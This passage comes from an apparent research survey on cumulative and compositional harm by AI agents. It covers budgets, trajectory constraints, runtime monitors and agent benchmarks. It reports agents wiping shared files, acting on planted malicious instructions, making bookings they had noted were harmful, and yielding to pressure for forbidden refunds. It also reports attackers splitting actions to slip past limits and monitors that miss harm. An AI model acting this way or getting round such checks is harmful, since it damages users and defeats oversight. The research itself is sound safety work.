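Yu and colleagues use a different kind of budget for an agent that keeps files on a local computer but relies on a more powerful cloud model for planning. The cloud model receives only a simplified description of the files, and local software limits how much the agent can disclose about each one. On 60 tasks, the system disclosed none of the sensitive items and lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness. But Yu and colleagues define total exposure as the largest disclosure about any single object, not the sum over all objects. This definition makes sense when the danger is that somebody will identify one file, but it does little to stop the cloud model from inferring the whole project's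 purpose from small disclosures about every file.

The loss per step isn't always steady. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counted the protected facts that agents disclosed over conversations of up to 20 turns. The average rose from 0.020 per conversation after one turn to 0.321 after 20. Of the 311 disclosures, 188 came between the first turn and the third, and only 69 in the last ten turns. A budget that counted every turn equally would badly underestimate the loss in the early turns.

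Agents also use very different protections together, such as noisy statistics, rules about who may open a file, and filters on messages. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, the most important technical gap is the lack of any method for combining these into one guarantee.

### Risk budgets for AI agents

A risk budget must set how much each action counts against it, and this can again let small steps count for nothing. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) adapts a method from insurance. Before an agent changes a database or pays a refund, software calculates a toll and allows the action only if the toll fits within the remaining reserve. In tests with three language models working on a real database, this prevented all losses when the reserve was small. But the reserve needed to allow half of the agents' proposed authority varied 22-fold across four settings,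 so a designer can't copy a budget's size from one job to another.

Under Chen's rules, payments below a fixed cap have no toll. If the cap were $50, an agent could pay a thousand $49 refunds without using any of its reserve. Chen cites a companion proof that splitting an action doesn't help within one accounting period, but actions with no toll add nothing to the account, however many there are.

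In *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), each action counts against a budget according to the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery. The estimate is cautious, so the real loss should be higher only 5% of the time. Software outside the agent's control reserves this amount before the action happens and refuses the action if the budget can't cover it. Mohammadi tested this in a simulation with fifty purchasing agents sharing one budget. With only limits on each purchase and on how often each agent could buy, total losses averaged 2.4 times what the company would tolerate. With the budget, they averaged about half the tolerated amount and never exceeded it in 300 runs.

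An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments got the whole sum past the limits on single purchases. Under the budget, only $459,000 went through, however small the payments were. Mohammadi also tried a simpler safeguard that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit. When losses were reported late, they still reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already made purchases they couldn't undo.

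These results depend on setting the charges correctly. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, with no warning from the account. Charges four times too high were safe but blocked 95% of the proposed spending. In another test, the event that made all the agents buy at once also made their losses harder to recover. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the account showed a safe balance, because the software had set each charge as if the losses were unrelated.

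Resets and refunds are difficult here too. When Mohammadi renewed the budget at the start of each of three periods, an attacker who spread purchases across them completed 72% of the plan. A single budget for all three periods did no better, because it either blocked ordinary work or had no effect. The design refunds an agent's charge if the agent cancels an order or compensates for the loss, but the simulation didn't include refunds, and Mohammadi warns that attackers might manipulate them.

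The budget also needs a common unit. Mohammadi can measure purchases in dollars, but leaked data, broken services and damaged reputations are hard to convert into money. A separate budget for each kind of harm, which Mohammadi didn't test, would avoid arbitrary exchange rates. But an agent could then use up every budget at once, and somebody would still have to decide whether the combined harm was acceptable.

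## Constraints on the whole trajectory

Software that enforces a budget can block a step, but it can't help the agent decide which steps are worth using it on. An agent that ignores the budget until it runs out may use it all on trivial work in the morning and have nothing left for an emergency in the afternoon. Designers can avoid this by building the budget into the problem that the agent learns to solve. The budget is then a trajectory-level constraint, a condition that the trajectory must meet as a whole, regardless of its individual steps.

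### A cap on the average run

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent's problem by its states, its actions, the reward for each step, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cap d. The agent must find a policy that maximises

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

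while keeping

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost of each step, and E is the average over all runs the policy could produce.

Because the cap applies to an average, a policy can meet it even if half its runs do twice as much harm as the cap allows, as long as the other half do none. Suppose the farm's agent has a cap of 499 mm and tosses a coin before it starts. On heads it makes 9,980 draws, which lower the water table by 998 mm, and on tails it makes none. The average fall is 499 mm and the average earnings are 4,990 units. An agent that always makes 4,990 draws has the same averages, so the two policies count as equally good, even though the first has an even chance of ruining the wells.

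*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 90 out of 100 runs have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, well within a cap of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the cap. The stronger-sounding guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers only averages. With high probability, every policy the method tries has an average cost within the cap, but a single run can still exceed it.

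Many learning methods enforce the cap on the average with a per-step penalty, which they raise when the average exceeds the cap. At the farm, the penalty that just meets the cap is 10 units per millimetre, and at that level the agent is indifferent between pumping steadily and tossing the coin.

### The worst runs, or every run

A stricter constraint applies to the bad runs. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share α of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it as a cost constraint, with the definition

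CVaR_α[C] = E[C | C ≥ q]

where C is a run's total cost and q is the cost that separates the worst share α from the rest. In the example with 100 runs, the worst tenth cost 100 on average, so a cap of 25 on this figure would rule the policy out. But the worst half cost only 20 on average, so a designer who chose α = 0.5 would accept the same policy. And even with α = 0.1, one run in a hundred could cost 250 if the other 99 cost nothing.

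This constraint is also harder to learn. Reinforcement-learning agents usually calculate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that this calculation doesn't work on the original states because CVaR depends on entire trajectories. Whether one more unit of cost puts a run among the worst depends on how much cost the run has already accumulated. The classic remedy is to add a variable to the state.

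The strictest constraint requires every run's total cost to stay within d with probability 1 ("almost surely"). *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) requires this at every moment as well as at the end. If costs can only add up, the two requirements are the same, because a total that has passed d can't come back down. They differ if the agent can reverse its effects. For example, a farm that refilled the aquifer by December could end the year within its cap even though the wells had failed in the summer.

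McMahan and Zhu show that the agent can find an optimal policy if it keeps track of its cumulative cost. But they prove that finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The problem is manageable if the costs aren't too precise, since there are then fewer possible totals to tell apart. Otherwise, their efficient methods find a policy that may slightly exceed the budget.

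### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Sauté RL, a method from 2022 whose name is short for "safety augmented", lets ordinary learning algorithms handle a cap on every run. It adds one number to the state, the remaining budget z. This starts at d and changes after each step by the rule

z₀ = d, z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

where c_t is the cost of the latest step and γ is the discount factor for costs. The experiments used γ = 1, so the rule simply subtracted each cost from the budget.

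Sauté RL also replaces the agent's normal reward with −n at every step once z is negative. In theory n is infinite, so even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected loss infinite. Any policy with a finite expected loss therefore stays within the budget with probability 1. The new problem has no separate constraint, so any standard learning algorithm can work on it. The agent can also learn to behave differently when little of its budget remains.

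In practice n has to be finite, so the cap becomes a very large penalty again. Suppose n is 200 and 50 steps remain. Overspending now would bring penalties of 200 × 50 = 10,000. If a step has a one-in-a-million chance of overspending, its expected penalty is only 0.01, so the agent will take that step for a reward of 1.

The developers tested Sauté RL on simulated machines. In one test, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while limiting the time it spent near a forbidden angle, with a budget of 30. They added Sauté RL to three standard algorithms, trained each one five times, and tested every trained policy on 100 runs. All of these runs stayed within the budget, but some runs exceeded the budget with methods that constrained the average.

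The next table compares four ways of training the same algorithm on two harder tasks, using costs recorded during training. Each cell gives the average cost of a run, followed by the costs that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed.

| Constraint | Robot arm, budget 10 | Wheeled robot, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / 19.1 / 19.4 | 16.2 / 52.0 / 55.1 |
| Average run | 6.4 / 12.4 / 14.9 | 19.2 / 52.0 / 55.1 |
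| Worst 1% of runs | 7.8 / 13.9 / 17.4 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 33.0 |
| Every run (Sauté RL) | 4.5 / 8.8 / 9.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The wheeled robot experiment is a real example of the coin-toss problem. With a constraint on the average, the robot's mean cost of 19.2 was just within the budget, but at least one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more. Sauté RL almost eliminated these runs and scored about 6% less on the task. Its average cost of 0.2 shows that it still had a few violations. The robot arm comparison is less fair because the methods that used an adjustable penalty hadn't finished learning.

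The developers also tested the method with each part removed in turn. Without the changed reward, an agent balancing a double pendulum behaved much like one with no constraint. Without the remaining budget in its state, the agent was too cautious and left much of the budget unused. It did the task considerably worse, presumably because it couldn't track how much budget was left. Removing the budget from the state did little damage on the simpler pendulum, where all the runs began in nearly the same position. Those runs had similar budgets left at each moment, so the agent had less need for a separate record.

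Sauté RL does not prevent an agent from exceeding its budget while it is still learning. It also adds a number to the state for every constraint, which slows learning. But a designer can train an agent on many different budgets and choose the actual one later.

### The smallest budget that keeps a step safe

An agent with some budget left may already be in trouble, because a cheap step can commit it to expensive ones. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, calculate the smallest budget that makes a step safe. They count damage in whole units and allow at most Δ units in any run. For a step a in state s, the minimal budget k is

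k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over next steps a′ of k(s′, a′)]

The "max" is for the case of worst luck, and the "min" is for the case where the agent chooses as safely as it can afterwards. A policy keeps every run within the cap if and only if it never takes a step whose k exceeds the remaining budget.

Suppose the farm has a large pump that causes one unit of damage whenever it starts. It usually stops on command, but one time in a hundred it sticks and causes a second unit. The minimal budget for starting the pump is therefore the larger of 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, which is 2. An agent with one unit of budget left must leave the pump off, even though one unit would be enough 99% of the time.

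The probability of the bad outcome doesn't enter the formula, so the agent only has to discover which outcomes are possible. This takes much less experience than estimating how likely they are. With 100 states, 5 actions in each, and a probability of at least 1 in 100 for every possible outcome, about 1,600 trials of each action are enough to find all the outcomes with 99% confidence. But the number of trials rises in proportion to the rarity of the outcomes, reaching about 16 million for one-in-a-million accidents.

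A rule that ignores probability can also be too strict. If a step has any chance of doing unlimited damage, its minimal budget is infinite and the agent is never allowed to take it. Driving a car would probably fail this test. Before applying the rule outside a simulation, a designer has to decide which remote possibilities to leave out of the model, so the guarantee that every run is safe covers only the possibilities that remain.

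Castellano and colleagues compare the two kinds of cap in a game with two moves. One move earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, and the other ends the game. With a cap of 5 units of damage on every run, the best policy makes the first move five times and then ends the game. With a cap of 5 on the average damage across runs, one best policy makes the first move with probability 5/6 every time. Both policies earn 5 units of reward on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs and more than 10 in about 13%.

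### Newer ways to track the budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté RL's method to text. Each new token, a word or part of a word, is a step. A separate model assigns a safety cost to the unfinished answer, and the system subtracts that cost from a remaining budget. The system compares several possible continuations and uses a small network to predict which will end well, so it doesn't need to retrain the language model. The paper proves that an exact solution would be safe almost surely (with probability 1), but the working system only approximates that solution with a learned predictor and a limited search. In tests, its answers were safe 91.04% of the time with one model and 100% with another.

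Brahmanage and Kumar identify a different problem with tracking the exact budget. Suppose an agent has 10 units left and can take a step that uses none of them but leads, with equal probability, to a state where finishing safely takes 4 units or one where it takes 12. The average is 8, so the step appears to be within budget. But if the agent reaches the second state, it doesn't have enough units to finish safely, and no remaining action is acceptable.

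Castellano and colleagues would forbid the step because its minimal budget is 12. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) allows it and adjusts the budget for luck. The step leaves 10 − 8 = 2 units to spare, so the new budget is 4 + 2 = 6 after good luck and 12 + 2 = 14 after bad luck. These budgets average 10, and the agent always has an acceptable action. But the guarantee again covers only the average, since an unlucky run may spend 14.

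The agents learned from recorded data instead of by trial and error, which matters when mistakes during training would be dangerous. They were tested on 38 simulated tasks in three groups, where average costs were 57%, 67% and 81% of the cap. Only one of the four competing methods also stayed within the cap on average in all three groups, and it earned less reward in the third group. But on one task, the average cost was 79% of the cap with a standard deviation of 210%, so some results must have been far above the cap.

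Some agents run indefinitely and so have no final total. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated violation z to the state, where earlier restraint can offset later excess. Instead of Sauté RL's infinite penalty, they change the reward to

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative, rises slowly at first, and then becomes a straight line. Another unit of violation therefore costs more as the total grows, up to a fixed maximum. Over a whole run the middle terms cancel, so the agent's adjusted reward is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final violation.

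They prove that, while the agent learns, both its lost reward and its total violation are very likely to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. If it runs 100 times as long, it may do about ten times as much excess damage. The average violation per step falls towards zero, but the total has no fixed cap.

### What a step-by-step check can enforce

A designer who can't retrain an agent, or doesn't trust what it has learned, can add a separate check that approves or refuses each step as it comes. Some constraints on the whole trajectory can't be enforced this way, however well the check works.

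In the 1980s, the computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider precisely defined two kinds of requirement, safety properties and liveness properties. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a safety property as one that forbids some "bad thing". Any run that breaks it does so within some finite beginning, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. No finite beginning can break it, because the good thing might still happen later.

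| Requirement | Can a finite beginning of one run break it? |
|---|---|
| The total fall never exceeds 499 mm | Yes |
| The agent never opens an account before checking the owner's identity | Yes |
| The agent eventually returns the water it took | No |
| In the long run, at most 5% of steps do harm | No |
| The average fall over all possible runs is at most 499 mm | No, because it isn't a fact about one run |

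An agent could behave badly on every step for a year and still meet the fourth requirement by behaving well forever after. The fifth requirement is the constraint used in constrained Markov decision processes. A check on a single run can't enforce it directly, because an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one could both produce the same run. A designer who wants to rely on a step-by-step check should therefore cap the harm in every run, which also keeps the average within the cap.

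In 2000 Schneider described checks as automata, simple machines that update an internal state as they observe each action. The state summarises the relevant history. If the current state doesn't allow an action, the automaton stops the run. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) explains that a check that can only stop the run can enforce only safety properties. Later designs, called edit automata, can also replace, suppress or insert actions, so they can enforce some liveness properties.

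The power to insert actions matters even for some safety properties. Suppose the farm must return 100 mm of water by the end of December. Anyone can see on 1 January whether it has broken this rule. But stopping the agent wouldn't return the water, so the check would need to turn on the refill pump itself, early enough to meet the deadline.

### Why the check needs a memory

A budget is a safety property, so an automaton can enforce it. But a check with no memory cannot enforce it if the check allows any repeatable step that uses some of the budget. If each such step uses an amount c of a budget d, where 0 < c ≤ d, the agent exceeds the budget once it has taken the step more than d/c times.

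1. A check without memory must give the same verdict whenever it sees the same step in the same circumstances.
2. If the verdict is "refuse", the check blocks a step that the budget could have covered.
3. If the verdict is "allow", the agent can repeat the step until it has taken it more than d/c times. The total is then more than d.

Making the check's decision random doesn't help. If the check allows the step with any probability above zero, it could allow the step too many times in a row. A short memory also fails, because if the check covers only the last 100 steps, an agent can clear its record by pausing for 100 steps.

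The check can enforce the cap d by keeping a running total S, which starts at zero. It allows a step that would add c to S if S + c ≤ d, and refuses it otherwise. S starts within the cap, allowed steps keep it there, and refused steps don't change it, so S never exceeds d. The check also refuses only steps that would have broken the cap.

The check doesn't need the rest of the history, or even its own record if it can observe the cumulative effect of earlier actions. At the farm, a check that reads the water gauge before every draw can refuse once the water table has fallen 499 mm, because the level reflects all the earlier draws. The proof about memory applies only when what the check can observe looks the same after a thousand steps as after one. This is often the case, for example when each refund request concerns a different customer.

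The second argument assumes that c is never less than the actual damage, and that the agent can stop without causing more. If stopping could cause damage, the check should compare the remaining budget with Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget for the step instead of c.

### Steps that shrink near the limit

The running-total check allows full-sized steps until the budget is gone. This is risky when a machine can't stop at once or its measurements are slightly wrong. Control engineers often use a barrier function instead, which makes the agent slow down as it approaches the limit.

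A barrier function h measures the margin that remains. It is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. In its simplest form, the rule for each step is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × h(present state)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.01, no step may use more than 1% of the remaining margin. After t steps, at least (1 − a)ᵗ of the original margin is left, so the margin never falls below zero.

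At the farm, h could be 499 mm minus the fall so far. The first draw could then be as large as 4.99 mm. After a fall of 400 mm the limit would be 0.99 mm, and once the margin was below 10 mm the check would block the usual draw of 0.1 mm. The agent would make 4,891 draws, 99 fewer than under the plain budget, and leave almost 10 mm in reserve in case the gauge was wrong. The owner's original limit would have stayed at 1 mm even when the aquifer was nearly empty.

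This method depends on choosing h well. For a car approaching a wall, the distance to the wall is a poor choice, because a fast car may be too close to stop while the distance is still positive. The function has to account for speed and braking, so that the car always has some move that satisfies the rule. Choosing such a function takes the same foresight as calculating a minimal budget, and it can be very difficult for an agent whose actions have complicated effects.

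The method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a new threshold at each step, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the situation. The simplest rule of this kind would divide the budget equally among the remaining steps. With 499 mm to cover 10,000 steps, the threshold would start at 0.0499 mm and block every 0.1 mm draw. The agent would have to wait 5,010 steps for the threshold to reach 0.1 mm, and could then pump at every step until the end. The agent would stay within the cap, but crops that needed water early would die.

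### Written rules for language-model agents

Most of these methods need a numerical cost for each step. A company that uses a language-model agent to serve customers is more likely to have a written policy, with some rules that depend on what has already happened. In one test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a customer asked to return a camera. Shop policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity first. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details, even though a second language model was checking its actions against the policy.

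Looking up an order is an ordinary action, and it was wrong only because an earlier step had been skipped. Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C to enforce rules about which steps must come first.

1. A developer writes each rule in a small formal language. A rule can require, for example, that one action comes before or after another.
2. The system records every action, its result and relevant facts from the company's database.
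3. When the agent proposes an action, the system adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the run could still end without breaking a rule.
4. If it couldn't, the system blocks the action and makes the language model generate another.

The third step also lets Agent-C handle rules about what must happen later. If every refund requires a confirmation email, the agent may issue the refund, but its run can't end normally until it has sent the email. The rule would be a liveness property for an agent that ran forever, but here the end of the run is a deadline.

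The researchers compared four arrangements on simulated customer-service tasks. AgentSpec also uses formal rules, but its rules can't refer to facts in the company's database. DynaGuard is the language model that served as a judge in the camera case. The table gives the results for one open model, Qwen3-32B. The first two columns of figures cover 115 shop tasks, and the times also cover 50 airline tasks.

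| Safeguard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 333 seconds |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 494 seconds |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 409 seconds |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 480 seconds |

With Agent-C, the agent took 44% longer than with no safeguard but completed twice as many tasks within the policy. Blocking a bad action can help the agent finish because it gets another chance to find an acceptable one. On the airline tasks, however, the same model completed slightly more with AgentSpec (39%) than with Agent-C (36%).

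Stronger models needed less help with ordinary customers but still broke rules under pressure. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93% of ordinary runs. When simulated customers tried to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account, it took the harmful action in 29% of cases, compared with none when Agent-C was used.

Kamath and colleagues prove that the system can't approve an action that breaks its rules, so its score of 100% mainly confirms that the software works. They also count a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy, so a system that always follows the policy automatically gets a harm score of zero. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the company's data while the agent works, which may be false when several agents share a database.

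Agent-C's rules mostly relate one action to another, and none of its basic rule types adds up an amount over the whole run. But a rule can refer to facts in the database, so a developer could write one that capped the day's total if the refund software recorded it. Writing the rules may not be the main obstacle, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language and its version gave the same results as the researchers' own.

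Someone must anticipate a harm before they can write a constraint against it. If a shop's policy has no cap on total refunds, an agent can confirm every customer's identity, return each payment to the original card, approve a thousand doubtful claims and still score 100%. Other harms are hard to specify even when someone has anticipated them. In Li and colleagues' scenario, an assistant's kind replies slowly make a user more isolated. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, and nobody has a measure of isolation, so a developer would have no specific action to block or total to cap.

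## Tests of language-model agents

Researchers have tested language-model agents, without a rule that identifies the harm, on tasks in which each step looks acceptable but the whole run does damage. These tests mix two kinds of harm.

In composed harm, different steps combine to cause damage. An agent might read a file of passwords to fix a login error and later upload its working folder to an outside server. Either step could be fine without the other. In repeated harm, the agent takes the same small step many times, and the damage depends on how many. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, which total $270.

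Most of the tests measure composed harm. An agent could become good at spotting dangerous combinations of actions and still never count its purchases, so good results on these tests don't show that it would have stopped the pump.

### Damage to a project's files

Hu and colleagues gave 13 models 716 tasks each in SABER, their test of coding agents. Each task took place in a simulated software project with its own code, settings and history, and anything the agent deleted stayed deleted for the rest of the run. In 289 tasks, the project's files or the output of its tools contained malicious instructions. Another 186 had no attacker, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky one. In the remaining 241, a note or setting in the project indicated that the requested action would be unsafe there.

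The researchers labelled each run in four stages.

1. Software recorded the agent's commands, their output and any changes to the project.
2. Fixed rules searched this record for harmful commands and changes, such as mass deletion. They caught about 70% of the harmful runs.
3. A language model read the run and looked for harm that the rules had missed. It also judged whether the harm was "compositional", meaning that it came from a sequence of individually benign-looking actions. Software could apply this label too, for example when an agent read sensitive data and then sent it elsewhere.
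4. The researchers left out runs in which the agent got nowhere or refused a task it could have done safely. Otherwise a useless model would have looked safe.

The share of the remaining runs that contained compositional harm ranged from 5.7% to 37.6%, depending on the model, and averaged 21.0%. Hu and colleagues separately measured "propagating" harm, which spreads beyond the task's intended target, as when an agent changes a startup file that affects every later session. Its rate ranged from 3.9% to 13.9% and averaged 8.9%.

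| Model | Any harm | Compositional harm | Propagating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% | 12.1% | 9.3% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 75.4% | 19.3% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 24.8% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 37.6% | 9.4% |

The two measures peak in different kinds of task.

| What the task put at risk | Compositional harm | Propagating harm |
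|---|---|---|
| Access without permission | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| Connections to outside networks | 30.8% | 16.1% |
| Leaks of private information | 28.1% | 13.6% |
| Excessive powers for a user or program | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Lasting changes to later sessions | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Tampering with code | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| Loss of data | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| Loss of files | 8.1% | 0.1% |

A leak usually takes several steps, because the agent has to find the information and then send it somewhere. Losing files seldom requires a combination of actions, since one command can delete a folder.

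Compositional harm occurred even without an attacker. It occurred in 15.0% of runs where the agent simply had a choice of methods and 24.1% of runs where the project contained a warning, compared with 23.0% of runs with malicious instructions.

Even so, about seven in ten harmful runs in SABER were not labeled compositional. In one task, an agent had to remove one project's old files from a shared disk. It could read some notes and then move those files aside, or use a quicker tool that wiped every project's files. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the files, while DeepSeek-R1 wiped the disk's shared store in a single step.

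The compositional rates are also less certain than the overall harm rates. Human reviewers agreed with 350 of 360 outcomes that involved the language-model judge, but they checked only whether each run was harmful and how it ended. They didn't check whether the judge correctly distinguished harmful combinations of steps from single bad steps.

### Harmful goals in ordinary-looking steps

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,653 harmful goals, each divided into steps that looked like routine computer work. The agents ran in isolated environments, and a language model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had done the harmful thing. Most of the models tested had openly available weights.

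In Feng and colleagues' tests, the harm rate depended heavily on the program that connected the model to its tools. Kimi-K2 did harm in 24.6% of cases in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. When Hu and colleagues ran 100 of their own tasks with three such programs, the average harm rate stayed between 68% and 71%. Their rates may have varied less partly because they excluded runs that made no progress, and two of the programs produced about twice as many of these as the third. Feng and colleagues counted every case, so an agent that lacked the skill to do the harm looked safe.

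They also asked the judge for a verdict after successive rounds of a run. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the table gives the share of cases the judge considered harmful.

| Program | After one round | After three rounds | After the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.5% | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| IFlow | 23.5% | 67.6% | 64.2% |
| OpenClaw | 29.9% | 68.1% | 64.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that testing only the first round would miss most of the harm. This is right for IFlow and OpenClaw, but in Claude Code the figure after one round was already more than three-quarters of the final one. The small drop at the end is odd, since later rounds can't change whether harm happened in earlier ones. The judge may have assessed the same harm differently when it had more to read.

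Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested whether a long task can hide a harmful step among many innocent ones. They used eight models, 375 harmful tasks of three lengths and 60 harmless tasks, with simulated tools that returned prepared answers. Making the tasks longer didn't consistently reduce refusals, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest.

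Ma and colleagues suspect that agents only looked safer on long tasks because they failed to plan them and gave up. Another of their results fits this explanation poorly, because refusals rose when the researchers told the agents which tool to use at each step, which removed most of the planning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27% of harmful tasks when it chose its own tools and 70% when it was told which to use. Planning seems to have distracted this model from the harm more often than it made the model give up.

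The timing of refusals matters more for cumulative harm, because there may be nothing to refuse at the first step. Six of the eight models almost always refused at the start or not at all. GPT-5 began work and then stopped in 57% of tasks, which accounted for three-quarters of its refusals. It carried out only about 14% of the harmful steps, compared with 79% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B-Instruct also had a low figure, 24%, though it refused almost entirely at the start. But an agent that decides only at the start has no later chance to notice harm that builds up as it works.

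### Facts on different pages

An agent may see all the facts it needs and still fail to combine them. In one of the 600 scenarios in *SEAM*, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The researchers compared each task with a harmless version that differed in one fact, such as a cooler tub. They scored the runs from the booking site's records, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

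Models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instructions stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The models were able to do the tasks, since they completed at least 91.8% of the harmless versions.

The agents had also received the facts, because the page about the person loaded in at least 99.3% of runs. The researchers then showed some of the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With extended reasoning on, the models' answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases, including most of those in which they had earlier made the booking. One DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before making at least 81% of its harmful bookings.

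This suggests that a safeguard may fail if it relies on the agent to notice a growing total. The agent might note that the water table had fallen 499 mm and still make the next draw.

*SEAM* also has some of the best evidence on newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the harmful booking, and GPT-6.1-sol at its lowest reasoning setting made it in 3.6% of runs. These rates were low partly because the models did less. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78.4% of the harmless versions of the task, and GPT-6.1-sol completed 83.6%. At its highest setting, GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in 0.2% of runs, but it completed only 24.2% of the harmless versions because it usually ran out of steps.

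Newer models are much better at avoiding this kind of composed harm. The newest models tested in SABER were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so its rates may well overstate how often the best agents of late 2026 would do damage. But an agent that improves on this problem can still be unreliable in other ways. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added four everyday hazards to simulated phone and web tasks, such as a message from a friend asking the agent to change what the user had requested. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the tasks without the hazards and 56.0% with all four.

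### Judging one step or the whole run

A check needs a record of earlier steps to enforce a budget. Experiments suggest that this record also helps detect composed harm but isn't enough on its own.

Feng and colleagues tested four guard models, which are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe, on the written steps of each harmful task. The guards flagged between 0.9% and 4.1% of the tasks when given only the first step, and between 15% and 27% when given all the steps. Even with all the steps, the best guard missed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Every task was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the longer text would have caused.

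*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could stop an agent after the first sign of danger but before the step that would cause irreversible harm. Sixteen models read 1,139 recorded runs one turn at a time, with the full history so far, and decided at each turn whether to stop the agent. They also had to name the correct type of risk.

GPT-4o did best, at 40.7%, and the average was 28.2%. The models usually erred by stopping too soon. On average, they interrupted 46.6% of runs before there was any sign of danger, which would make them frustrating to work with. Many of the openly available models were reacting to alarming words, which a log of groundwater draws wouldn't contain, and they lost most of their ability when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones.

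This test used mostly older models, and another language model had generated the runs. Each run had to contain a warning sign and then a clear point of no return. The farm's record has a point of no return at draw 5,000, but nothing before it looks like a warning unless the monitor knows how far the water table can safely fall.

A monitor could instead try to forecast violations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's run as a chain of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next, and estimates the chance of a violation in the next few steps. All the agents in its experiments eventually reached a violation when unsupervised. This result may be less alarming than it sounds, because in such a model any lasting chance of a violation at each step becomes a certainty if the run continues for long enough and can't end safely first. The time taken to reach a violation is more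 informative. In the experiments, some types of task had sharp points of no return and others did not, so a monitor would need different thresholds for different types of task.

Even a full record of an agent's actions can leave out their effects. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia (2026) compared judges that used the same language model but looked at different evidence. In two simulated environments, a judge that read only the agent's trajectory found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a judge that inspected the resulting files and data raised this to 94%. In a third environment, the figure rose from 67% to 77%.

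### The same small harm, many times

There is much less evidence about repeated harm, and most of it is indirect. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* counts disclosures turn by turn, which makes it one of the few tests to measure a growing total. AgentHazard includes tasks that use up computing power or run up costs, and agents carried out between 17% and 97% of them. But someone had set out to cause that harm, and the judge looked for signs that the plan had succeeded. The test didn't measure whether an agent with an innocent task would notice its own mounting costs.

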